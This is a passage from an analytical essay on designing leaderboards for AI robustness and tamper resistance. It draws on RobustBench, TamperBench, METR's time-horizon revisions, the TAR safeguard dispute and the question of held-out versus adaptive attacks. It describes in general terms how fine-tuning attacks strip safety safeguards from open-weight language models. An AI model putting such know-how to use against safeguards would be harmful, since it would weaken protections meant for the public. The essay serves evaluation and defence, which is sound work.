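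The third reduction is missing from the leaderboard. Melamed and colleagues got a 2020 model down to 36.81%, but the table still has 36.88% in both columns. A lower CIFAR-10 result is also missing. In 2020, RobustBench listed a model trained for "local linearization" at its developers' own figure of 52.81%, but both columns of the 2026 table have AutoAttack's 52.84%. Neither omission affects any rank, but a column meant to hold the worst known result is accurate only if somebody notices every result and carries it over each time the site changes.

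### How much the objection matters

Unequal scrutiny seems to have done little damage to RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, three large drops in score account for 16 of the 18 changes in rank, and in all three the attack exposed a real weakness in how the model had gained its score. The other two changes come from two models swapping places over four photographs.

The most heavily attacked models also give some reassurance. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly try out new attacks on the same two classifiers, one from 2018 and one from 2019. If scrutiny alone lowered scores by much, it should show there. Yet both have the same figure in each column, 44.04% and 53.08%. On a separate public ranking of attacks against the 2018 model, the best three were within 0.07 points of one another. It seems that for classifiers trained in the usual way, AutoAttack finds nearly everything that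 years of further effort would find. (Another possibility is that lower results exist and nobody submitted them.)

That reassurance doesn't extend to unusual designs such as Adaptive Smoothing, which is eighth on CIFAR-10 and, like MixedNUTS, combines several networks. It has 68.06% in both columns, with no note of an adaptive attack. If it lost the same 0.37 points as MixedNUTS, it would fall to 67.69%, behind the ninth-place model at 67.73%. It might lose much more, or nothing. The table doesn't show which is more likely, because identical figures in the two columns may mean that people tried other attacks and failed, or that nobody tried.

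RobustML, an older leaderboard project, relied entirely on volunteers. It collected developers' claims alongside outside evaluations, with no standard attack that every model had to face. Croce and colleagues found that the outside evaluations didn't arrive often enough to give an up-to-date picture of the field. A column for the worst known result therefore seems to need a standard suite of attacks as well, so that even an entry nobody cares about has faced a serious attack.

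### Making scrutiny more equal

Publishing both scores is the easiest remedy, and RobustBench already does it. A reader who suspects that an entry has had more attention from attackers can check the AutoAttack column, where every entry faced the same test. But that column includes the misleading scores for MeanSparse and Stable Neural ODE, and the maintainers still have to choose one score to rank by. Where only one score fits, the best-known score is safer for someone who wants to use a model. Croce and colleagues used it in the list of models that comes with the RobustBench software.

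A record of who attacked which model would help readers interpret the gaps. RobustBench's notes cover successful attacks but not failed ones. The fourth CIFAR-100 model that Melamed and colleagues attacked scored 39.18% before and after, which counts slightly in its favor. But in the table it looks the same as a model that nobody outside the project has attacked. A log of failed attacks would fix this if each entry gave the attack's settings and the effort spent. Otherwise developers could pad the log with weak attacks on their own models. Researchers have little reason to write up an attack that didn't work, so the log would probably stay incomplete.

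The most thorough remedy is to run every successful outside attack on all the other entries. For a general method, that removes the inequality completely. The attack from Melamed and colleagues would suit this well, since it ran more than three times as fast as AutoAttack on each of the four CIFAR-100 models. (On CIFAR-10 it would add nothing, because there are only nine wrong classes and AutoAttack already targets all of them.)

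The remedy works less well for attacks built around one model's peculiarities. Running the MeanSparse attack on an ordinary classifier is just another run of Auto-PGD, so it doesn't show whether a different custom attack would expose some other weakness in that classifier. Results can also be hard to transfer between versions of the same defense. According to the note on k-Winners-Take-All, another evaluation reduced a different model with that defense to 0.16%. The leaderboard keeps 7.40% as the entry's score because the two results concern different checkpoints, but the 0.16% is probably more informative for a reader who wants to know whether the defense works.

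Unequal scrutiny is likely to be a worse problem for tampering. Far more people want to strip the safeguards from a popular model such as Llama 3.1 8B than from an obscure research checkpoint. Extra effort can also change a score by more than the models differ from one another. In TamperBench, giving one attack more harmful examples raised its score by more than the full range of scores among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If outsiders put that much effort into attacking only half of those models, the ranking within the group would mostly reflect which half they had picked.

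Tampering attacks, however, are usually easier to reuse. A set of harmful examples and a search over training settings will run on almost any open-weight model, whereas the approximation that defeated MeanSparse works only on models with the MeanSparse component. Maintainers could therefore run most of the successful outside attacks on every entry. Doing this effectively adds each attack to the standard suite, and the table mixes scores from before and after the change until the last run finishes.

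## The case for numbered releases with every entry re-run

Maintainers can avoid a mixed table by waiting to publish new scores until the last run finishes. On the third view, they freeze the attack suite for a stated period while they collect new attacks. At the end of the period, they settle on a new suite, run it on every entry and publish all the scores together under a new release number. Until then, the old table stays up and they test new models on the old suite. They also fix the judge, the utility test, the software and the exact checkpoints for each release, so any two scores in it come from the same test.

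Re-running old entries also shows how much the test has changed. Suppose a model has a worst-case score of 0.80 in release 1 and a newer model has 0.84 in release 2. The newer model looks worse. But if the older model scores 0.88 in release 2, the newer one is better by 0.04, and the new suite is simply harsher. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the worst-case scores in the two releases, $m$ the older model and $n$ the newer one. Then

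$$W_2(n)-W_1(m)=\underbrace{W_2(n)-W_2(m)}_{\text{difference between models}}+\underbrace{W_2(m)-W_1(m)}_{\text{difference between tests}}.$$

Without $W_2(m)$, nobody can tell how much of the total belongs to each part.

### The two versions of TamperBench

In effect, the TamperBench study has already had two releases. The first came out on 6 February 2026, and the team presented the second at KDD in August. Both cover nine attacks and 21 models, including the same five defended copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

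The versions of *TamperBench* reach very different conclusions about defenses. The first version calls Triplet a leading defense, and the ICLR 2026 abstract likewise calls it "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". The KDD version lists the same method as CRL (contrastive representation learning). It reports an average score of 0.85 over the malicious attacks, the same as for the undefended model, and a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 without the defense.

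The other main findings did not change. In both the ICLR abstract and the KDD version, jailbreak-tuning is usually the most severe attack, and training beyond the base model has opposite effects in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. According to the KDD version, this training is associated with lower harmfulness after tampering in Qwen3 and higher harmfulness in Llama 3. The finding that changed was about which defense works best, which is what most people would consult a leaderboard to learn.

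The team had changed several parts of the test in the meantime:

| | First version | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the jailbreak-tuning data | 2% | 100% |
| Training examples per fine-tuning attack | 64 to 5,000 | 1,350 |
| Longest training run in the search | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
| MMLU-Pro questions in the utility test | 140 | 560 |
| Name of the defense | Triplet | CRL |
| Conclusion | Triplet is a leading defense | Defenses largely fail |

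These changes were made together, so we can't tell from the two versions which one made Triplet lose its lead. The most obvious candidate is the share of harmful examples. Jailbreak-tuning comes from research on closed models, where an attacker has to send training data to the provider and hides a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to hide anything, so the KDD version uses only harmful examples. At a 2% share, even 5,000 training examples would include only 100 harmful ones.

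The experiment with Booster shows how a defense could lead in one release and fail in the next. Booster and the only other defense tested, a simplified version of TAR, both had some success against a weakened attack, which also used 2% harmful data. The simplified TAR cut the attack's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Both defenses failed against the full-strength attack. This evidence is only suggestive, because the weakened attack was plain LoRA fine-tuning with at most 64 training steps, and the experiment didn't include CRL.

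The larger utility test may have pushed scores the other way. If a model answers 45% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before the attack, the utility constraint requires at least 40.5% afterwards, so an attack that reduces its true accuracy to 37% should fail. With 140 randomly chosen questions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the damaged model would pass by luck about 20% of the time, compared with about 4% with 560 questions. These figures treat the starting accuracy as exact, and luck matters less if both tests use the same questions. A sweep picks the most harmful trial that passes, so letting fewer badly damaged models through will tend to lower the scores a little.

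The choice of judge could also have changed the conclusion, since CRL has a lower malicious average than the undefended model only under the fine-tuned judge. Under that judge, the released TAR checkpoint has a much larger lead, averaging 0.41 against the undefended model's 0.76. A release that changed only the judge could therefore change whether a defense appears to lead.

A number on each version would have helped readers. The title is almost the same in all three places, and "21 models and nine attacks" describes both tests. Someone who finds the ICLR abstract first can't tell from it that the team has since reached a different conclusion. One sentence in an appendix to the KDD version also still calls the defense by its old name, Triplet.

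The name TAR is a bigger problem because it refers to three different things in the KDD version. One is the checkpoint that TAR's developers released. Another is the team's own implementation of the method, which lowered the average malicious score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models tested. The third is the simplified version, whose simulated attacker takes one training step instead of 64. If a release listed "TAR" without the exact checkpoint, readers would not know which of the three had been scored.

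Even within the KDD version, some scores come from a different test. The two larger models were tested with LoRA fine-tuning using 64 examples and 30 trials, while the same type of attack in the main comparison used 1,350 examples from another collection and 40 trials. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is clearly easy to tamper with, but the gap of 0.10 between it and the 8-billion-parameter version fairly measures the effect of size only if the smaller model's score comes from a matching run, and the paper doesn't specify whether it does. A strict release policy would require running the main suite on the larger models before adding them to the table.

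Two members of the TamperBench team, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, also helped to develop CRL, so the revision went against their own method, which if anything makes it more credible. Leaderboard maintainers may not always be so candid, which is a good reason to announce a release's dates and rules before anyone knows the results.

### How METR separated two changes

Evaluators can change several things at once and still find out what each change did. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, did this when it revised its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

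METR revised its set of tasks because it had too few long ones to measure the strongest models well. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy for a model to cheat on. The number of tasks expected to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

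At the same time, METR replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with a more widely used program called Inspect. To separate the two changes, it ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks with old and new software. The results are time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
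| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For OpenAI's o3, the new tasks account for the whole increase. The new software lowered its time horizon on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. For GPT-4o, either change alone would have lowered the estimate from about nine minutes to about six. Neither change had much effect on the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The confidence intervals are wide, so small differences in the table may be noise. But when METR compared the models task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software.

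The TamperBench team could have done something similar with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its CRL copy. Testing every combination of four changes (harmful share, training examples, training steps and utility test) would take 16 versions of the suite. Starting from the old suite and making one change at a time would take only three versions between the old and the new. The effect of each change would depend somewhat on the order, as the figures for GPT-4o show, but readers would have a rough idea of why Triplet lost its lead.

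### What happens when some entries aren't re-run

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had scores under the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and very old ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR left out others because they were far from the best when released and were unlikely to affect the overall trend. It published the old and new estimates side by side and left a blank where it had no new one.

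The blanks matter more than they might seem to. These are five of the models, again with time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | |
| Grok 4 | 109 | |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |

Filling the blanks with the old figures would rank GPT-5 above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and o3 above both Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. All three comparisons were reversed when the models were run on the same test. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so none of these orders is certain. Still, the apparent reversals would come from re-scoring only one model in each pair. This is the practical argument for re-running every entry, and it is stronger for tamper resistance, where the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have worst-case scores within 0.04 of one another.

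METR's reason for skipping weaker models makes sense for a trend line, which depends mostly on the best model at each date, but not for a ranking, where every entry has a place. If the maintainers can't re-run an entry, they can leave it out of the new release and keep its score in the old one.

Measuring a trend also requires re-running entries. Between the two versions, METR's estimates for two early releases of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the time horizon of the best models since 2023 now appears to have doubled every 131 days instead of every 165, though the two versions cover slightly different sets of models, which may explain part of the change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

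The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days. But that longer series combines the two versions, using old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR had no new ones. The unchanged figure is therefore weak evidence that the revision did not affect the long-term trend.

A tampering leaderboard could have the same problem. Suppose a new release adds several attacks that work better on older models than on recent ones. Defenses would seem to be improving faster than in the previous release, although no model had changed. If the maintainers had re-run the older models, readers could compare the trends in the two releases and judge how much the conclusion depends on the choice of attacks.

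Open-weight models should be easier to re-run in one respect, because maintainers who have saved the weights can test them again years later, while a company can withdraw a closed model. The judge may be harder to preserve. TamperBench's rubric judge uses GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI could change or withdraw partway through a release. New entries would then be scored by a different judge from the old ones. The maintainers can store and run the fine-tuned judge themselves, so it is safer to rely on for re-runs, even if they prefer the rubric judge on other grounds.

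### Corrections between releases

Five weeks after the new version came out, METR found a mistake in the calculation itself. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains it. METR estimates the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length $t$ as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software was supposed to choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the model's results. It also contained a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too flat.

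A small error in $\beta$ can have a large effect on the time horizon of a strong model. If a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, solving the equation for $h$ gives $h=2\cdot 4^{1/\beta}$ hours. With the same success rate, the time horizon is 8 hours when $\beta=1$ and about 9.3 hours when $\beta=0.9$. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so there are few harder tasks to show where their success rate drops to half, and the estimate depends heavily on the slope. Weak models have the opposite problem, and the penalty tended to make their time horizons too short.

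METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR didn't need new tests, because the pass and fail results were still valid and it only had to fit the curves again. Delaying the correction until the next release would have left known errors in the table for no benefit.

The correction did make the version number less useful. After the fix, METR's post still refers to the "1.1 task suite", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists version 1.1 as current, alongside version 1.0. The January table, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, has the same label, so anyone who quotes a "1.1" estimate has to add a date. A leaderboard could solve this by numbering corrections too, so that release 2.1 would have the same attacks as release 2.0 but corrected scores.

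In its post, METR also tried several other ways of fitting the curves. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the time horizon by up to 35%, more than the correction had. But these are choices between defensible methods, and METR presented them to show how much the results depend on such choices. Leaderboard maintainers should probably fix outright errors immediately and save changes of method for the next release. If they adopted every improvement as soon as they thought of it, scores would keep changing for reasons unrelated to the models.

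A similar distinction would work for tampering. If a bug makes the judge count some refusals as harmful answers, the maintainers can correct every score from the saved answers. A serious bug would still require new runs, because the sweep might have selected different trials with a working judge. If a new judge agrees slightly better with human raters, the change can wait until the next numbered release.

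Re-running every entry makes the comparison consistent, but the result still depends on the judgment of whoever chooses the attacks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7, while most other models changed by only 5% to 10%. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. A suite of nine tampering attacks is much smaller than METR's set of 228 tasks, so replacing one attack could easily change a particular model's score by as much.

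### The wait for the next release

The main drawback of numbered releases is delay. If releases come out every $T$ months and re-runs take $R$ months, an attack published at a random time takes between $R$ and $T+R$ months to appear, or $T/2+R$ on average. With annual releases and two months of re-runs, the average delay is eight months and the longest is 14. Quarterly releases with one month of re-runs reduce the average to two and a half months, but the maintainers must pay for four rounds of re-runs a year.

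Until the next release, the leaderboard shows a score that the maintainers know is too favorable. On RobustBench, a strict release policy would have kept MeanSparse in first place until then, even after someone had submitted the attack that removed its lead. For open-weight models, people may download a model because of its good score and learn about the attack only later. Other developers may also copy the broken defense.

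How much the delay matters depends on what readers use the leaderboard for. A researcher comparing two training methods can usually wait a few months for a fair comparison. A company deciding whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model hardly needs the exact rank, but it needs to know about a new attack immediately because it can't take the weights back.

Waiting for the next numbered release makes most sense when a general attack is likely to raise many scores by similar amounts. Updating the entries one at a time would shuffle the ranking for weeks, because each model would drop when it was re-run. Waiting also makes sense for any change to the judge, the training data or the utility test, because such a change can move scores in either direction and old and new scores can't go in the same table. It makes less sense when an attack breaks a single model by a wide margin. If a leading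 defense goes from 0.60 to 0.85 while the other entries score about 0.80, there is little point in keeping the old ranking.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the ranking alone between releases but put a dated warning next to any entry with a confirmed break. The warning would include the outside result and the exact checkpoint, so readers wouldn't have to wait for the next release to learn about the break. The maintainers could also commit to an early release if a new attack breaks several of the leading entries. They would need to decide in advance how many, since otherwise they could time releases to favor their own defenses over their rivals'.

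Warnings also help with attacks built for one particular defense, which the maintainers often can't usefully run on the other entries. If the next release includes the result for that defense, its entry has faced an attack the others haven't, and the scores no longer all come from the same test.

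## The case that no standard suite is enough

A numbered release still gives every entry the same attacks, which some researchers think is the basic mistake. Most defenses rely on some peculiarity of the model, and an attacker who studies the model will target it. On this fourth view, a good score on a standard suite may just mean that nobody has studied the model yet, so only an adaptive attack shows how strong a defense is.

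The view comes from research on image classifiers, where new defenses kept failing soon after publication. In 2017 almost no developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether the better tests had produced better defenses. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all thirteen. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model. The developers had often tested with an attack that broke some earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. All but one of the teams accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

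Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. They sorted their methods into six themes, and even the most widely useful theme applied to only seven of the thirteen defenses. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

That conclusion now looks a little too strong. AutoAttack, which is fully automatic, finds most of the weakness in RobustBench's version of k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defenses. But RobustBench's results also suggest that a standard suite is much less reliable on novel designs, and most defenses against tampering are novel. There has already been a long dispute over how to test the best-known one.

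### The dispute over TAR

TAR's developers built two versions of their safeguard, one of which protects refusals. The dispute is about the other, which tries to keep a model from using expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They tested it with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that uses related expert knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%, so a successful safeguard keeps the model near 25% even after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

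In the first version of their paper, from 2024, the developers claimed that their safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They had tested it against 28 "adversaries", each a fine-tuning run with its own data and settings. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the evaluation on the released biosecurity checkpoints, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the safeguard could resist.

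The smallest change Qi and colleagues made to the attacks, reordering the training data, caused much of the drop in the defenses' measured robustness. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, with a new random order each time. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to only about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack passed 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70%. The best run is the one that matters, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. Similarly, at two of the three learning rates tested on RepNoise, another defense, its worst result in five runs was almost the same as the undefended model's.

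Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. A different prompt format raised the first released checkpoint's accuracy above 45% without fine-tuning. Accuracy also largely recovered after training on data that the safeguard was not meant to make the model forget, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the model.

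Qi and colleagues also objected to how the paper summarized its results. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both got past the safeguard, as TAR's developers had reported. An average almost hides such failures. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 70%, the mean would be about 28%.

In the revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, TAR's developers concede that one of their training datasets had contained much of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which were no longer vulnerable to a different prompt format. Qi and colleagues confirmed the fix but found that the new checkpoint reacted badly to harmless biology questions.

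The developers traced the other problem to a software bug that ignored their random seeds, so the tests used only data orders that the safeguard had already met in training. After fixing the bug, they ran one attack five times. The safeguard held for 500 steps in every run but became unreliable between 500 and 1,000. In their paper, they now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". Across 26 attacks, the new biosecurity model averages 35%, compared with 61% for the next-best method, but it scores 55% on general knowledge, while the undefended model scores 67%.

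The runs by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't directly refute the narrower claim. But the revised abstract still says that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards" within hundreds of steps, even though the results section reports uneven resistance to LoRA-style attacks and to some learning rates. The averages show progress over earlier methods but don't support a claim about every attacker.

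The drop from thousands of steps to hundreds fits the wider pattern in a 2025 review that *TamperBench* cites, where red-teaming by outsiders supports claims of resistance to only several hundred steps. Stephen Casper, the review's first author, also co-authored *TamperBench*.

Even a correct step count is a weak measure of security, because steps vary in size. Testing the model throughout the attack, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do, at least shows when a safeguard fails. The attack's cost in money is easier to interpret, and it is low. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps in one study of a fairly small model cost about $200. At that rate, 500 steps would cost $10. Each step costs more on a larger model, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

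The dispute is weaker evidence for adaptive attacks than it first appears. Most of the failures came from ordinary methods, such as running an attack again, using LoRA or switching to common software. A standard suite with 40 trials per attack would probably have found several of them. Qi and colleagues did design one attack specifically for TAR, after working out why some of the original attacks had failed, and it restored most of the model's accuracy almost every time. Studying the defense made the attack reliable, but the original attacks had already broken the defense in some runs.

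### Training against a known attack

Developers who know which attacks a leaderboard uses can train against them. This can produce real resistance and isn't necessarily cheating. TAR's developers trained one biosecurity model without a certain type of attack and another with a short version of it, then tested both on the same 26 attacks, two of which were longer versions of that type. Including the short version in training lowered the model's accuracy after those two attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and its average accuracy over all 26 from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two related attacks account for only about 2 points of the drop in the overall average, so accuracy after the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average. However, all 26 were fine-tuning attacks, and many were closely related.

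The TamperBench team's experiment with weakened LoRA fine-tuning shows how limited such resistance can be. The team first searched for the settings that made the weakened attack most effective on each undefended model, then for the defense settings that best resisted that one attack. Finally, they ran new searches against the tuned models, using both the weakened and full-strength attacks.

The new searches let the weakened attack adapt to the tuned defense, so Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B wasn't just resistance to one choice of settings. Booster worked much less well on the Llama-3-8B base model, where it lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, tuned and untuned defenses alike scored 0.82 or more, close to the average of 0.81 for that type of attack across the 21 models in the main study. So the tuned defenses gave no visible protection once the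 attacker could train for longer on more harmful data.

The experiment covered only two defenses and three models, but it suggests that developers who hide nothing could still get a misleading score by tuning against a suite that is too weak.

### What competitions have learned about overfitting

Organizers of machine learning competitions have a similar problem. Participants submit predictions, see their scores, adjust and submit again. After enough rounds, a high score may partly reflect luck on that particular test. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 100 sets of coin flips. The best set will score about 54%, although its expected score on new questions is still 50%.

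Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, keeps part of the test back for the final ranking. It also limits how often participants can submit and how precisely they see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to keep the public scores accurate too. Let $\hat R(f_t)$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the test, and let $R_{t-1}$ be the best error rate shown so far. With a margin $\eta$, the leaderboard shows

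$$R_t=\begin{cases}\hat R(f_t)\text{, rounded to a multiple of }\eta, & \text{if }\hat R(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\[2pt] R_{t-1}, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A participant who improves by less than the margin sees the old score again. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 the score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Each new score reveals something about the hidden answers, but the participant sees too few of them to fit the test closely. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is at most of the order of $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. With Kaggle's method, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 26%.

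The guarantee doesn't carry over to a suite of attacks, because several of its assumptions fail:

- **The test is a random sample.** Blum and Hardt assume that the test examples come at random from the same population as future examples. Researchers choose tampering attacks because they are well known or work well, and future attackers will choose theirs to succeed. There is no fixed population of attacks to sample from.
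- **The test is large.** TamperBench has nine attacks. With $n=9$ and $k=100$, the expression $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ is about 0.8, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.
- **The score is an average.** An average over a large random sample will be close to the average over the population. A worst-case score has no such property, since one new attack can raise it from 0.07 to 0.82.
- **Participants learn about the test only from their scores.** When the attacks are public, developers can run them at home as often as they like, and hiding small improvements on the leaderboard achieves nothing.

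The Ladder could still protect a hidden set of harmful prompts, since maintainers can write many of them and sample them at random. Even then, participants could weaken that protection by using multiple accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how overfitting can happen on Chatbot Arena, a large public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average.

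The companies also had unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. To see whether this mattered, Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. (Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this.)

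Singh and colleagues mainly propose publishing every score, limiting private versions and sharing data more fairly. These remedies depend on the organizers controlling the test. With a public attack suite, all developers have the same access, but nobody can count their private attempts. A developer could train 27 checkpoints, attack them all privately and submit the one that looks best. A rule against withdrawing scores wouldn't apply to the other 26, because they were never submitted.

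Adapting to the test also distorts results less here than on the Arena. A model that has learned to please Arena voters may be no more useful elsewhere, but a model that resists a published attack is harder to misuse with that attack. This doesn't show that it resists other attacks.

### Attacks that developers haven't seen

Held-out attacks are the closest equivalent of Kaggle's hidden test. The maintainers would keep some attacks secret, run them on each submitted checkpoint and publish only the scores. They would also need to run them on the undefended model, because a secret attack may just be stronger or weaker than the public ones. Let $W$ be a model's worst-case score on the public attacks and $H$ its worst-case score on the held-out attacks. For a defended model $d$ and its undefended original $u$, the quantity

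$$\big(H(d)-W(d)\big)-\big(H(u)-W(u)\big)$$

shows how much of the apparent protection disappears. If the defended model goes from 0.30 to 0.80 while the undefended one goes from 0.85 to 0.82, the result is 0.53, almost all of the original advantage of 0.55.

The held-out attacks should include different kinds of tampering. TAR's developers tested on attacks and data not used in training the safeguard, but all the attacks involved fine-tuning, so the tests didn't cover the training-free methods in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

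Keeping attacks secret makes faults in a benchmark harder to find. Qi and colleagues exposed the problems in TAR's evaluation because its developers had released both the code and the checkpoints. A fault like the one with the random seeds could go unnoticed for years in a secret test. Held-out attacks also bring back the unequal access that Singh and colleagues found, since whoever writes the attacks knows what they are. This is a practical concern in a field where people such as the co-developers of CRL also help to run the benchmark. And a secret attack won't stay useful forever, because developers can learn something about it from each published score and another team may publish something similar.

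An adaptive attack avoids the risk of leaks because developers can't train against an attack that doesn't exist yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified, and compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If developers later change the defense, someone has to design a new attack, which takes expert time.

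Maintainers could instead rotate the attacks, so that developers never have long to prepare for any one of them. But real attackers can keep using old attacks, so maintainers who drop them may miss a defense that no longer works against a well-known method. It would be safer to rotate only the held-out attacks and move each one into the public suite when its turn ends, which would also let outsiders check the old scores.

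Prizes might attract people to obscure models they would otherwise ignore. If every entry carried the same prize for the same period, attention would be spread more evenly, though famous models would probably still get more. An unclaimed prize would be hard to interpret, because the model might be strong or the prize too small. There seems to be no published trial of either rotation or prizes for tamper resistance, so the case for both rests on analogy.

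The most practical reply is to treat the standard suite as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein intended for AutoAttack. A model that fails it needs no adaptive attack, so at present nearly all of that work can be skipped. Standard attacks were enough to break all 21 models in the KDD study, so an expert's adaptive attack would have added little. The skeptics' argument will matter more when a defended model gets a low score and keeps its general ability. Then, TAR's history suggests checking repeated runs and common software first, and then asking an expert to attack that model.

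Qi and colleagues mention a useful precedent from the testing of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating limits the tools and the time but leaves the method to the expert. Maintainers could similarly give an outside expert the same number of working days and GPU-hours to attack each model that passes the suite. Experts differ in skill and some defenses take longer to understand, so the results would be too rough to separate two models a few hundredths apart, but precise enough to show whether a defense that leads the table deserves its rank.

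## Which new attacks should be admitted

An attack that breaks one leading defense will often run on other entries too, so the maintainers have to decide whether to add it to the suite. RobustBench has a written rule for this. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if a new attack is standardized, needs no tuning, and consistently does better on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation.

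The last two conditions are useful because Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks already overfit to the two classifiers researchers usually test them on, and because a longer search tends to find a little more, so a slow attack could win without a new idea. AutoAttack was still the standard in April 2026. The attack by Melamed and colleagues is faster and slightly stronger than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, but it can't do better on CIFAR-10, so it would have trouble meeting the rule.

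A tampering suite needs a different rule, because a new attack would usually be added to the old ones rather than replace them. Suppose an attack reaches only 0.30 on twenty entries but 0.90 on the twenty-first, where no earlier attack had passed 0.40. The attack doesn't do better "consistently", but that 0.90 is the most important result in the table. It is also unrealistic to require an attack with no settings to tune when the attack is a training run.

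### Seven criteria

A new tampering attack should:

1. stay within the leaderboard's threat model;
2. have code that is public or held in escrow;
3. come with a declared search space and budget;
4. meet the utility constraint;
5. produce answers that are really harmful, and not just answers that fool the judge;
6. work for someone other than its author;
7. raise the worst-case score of at least one entry on a reference panel.

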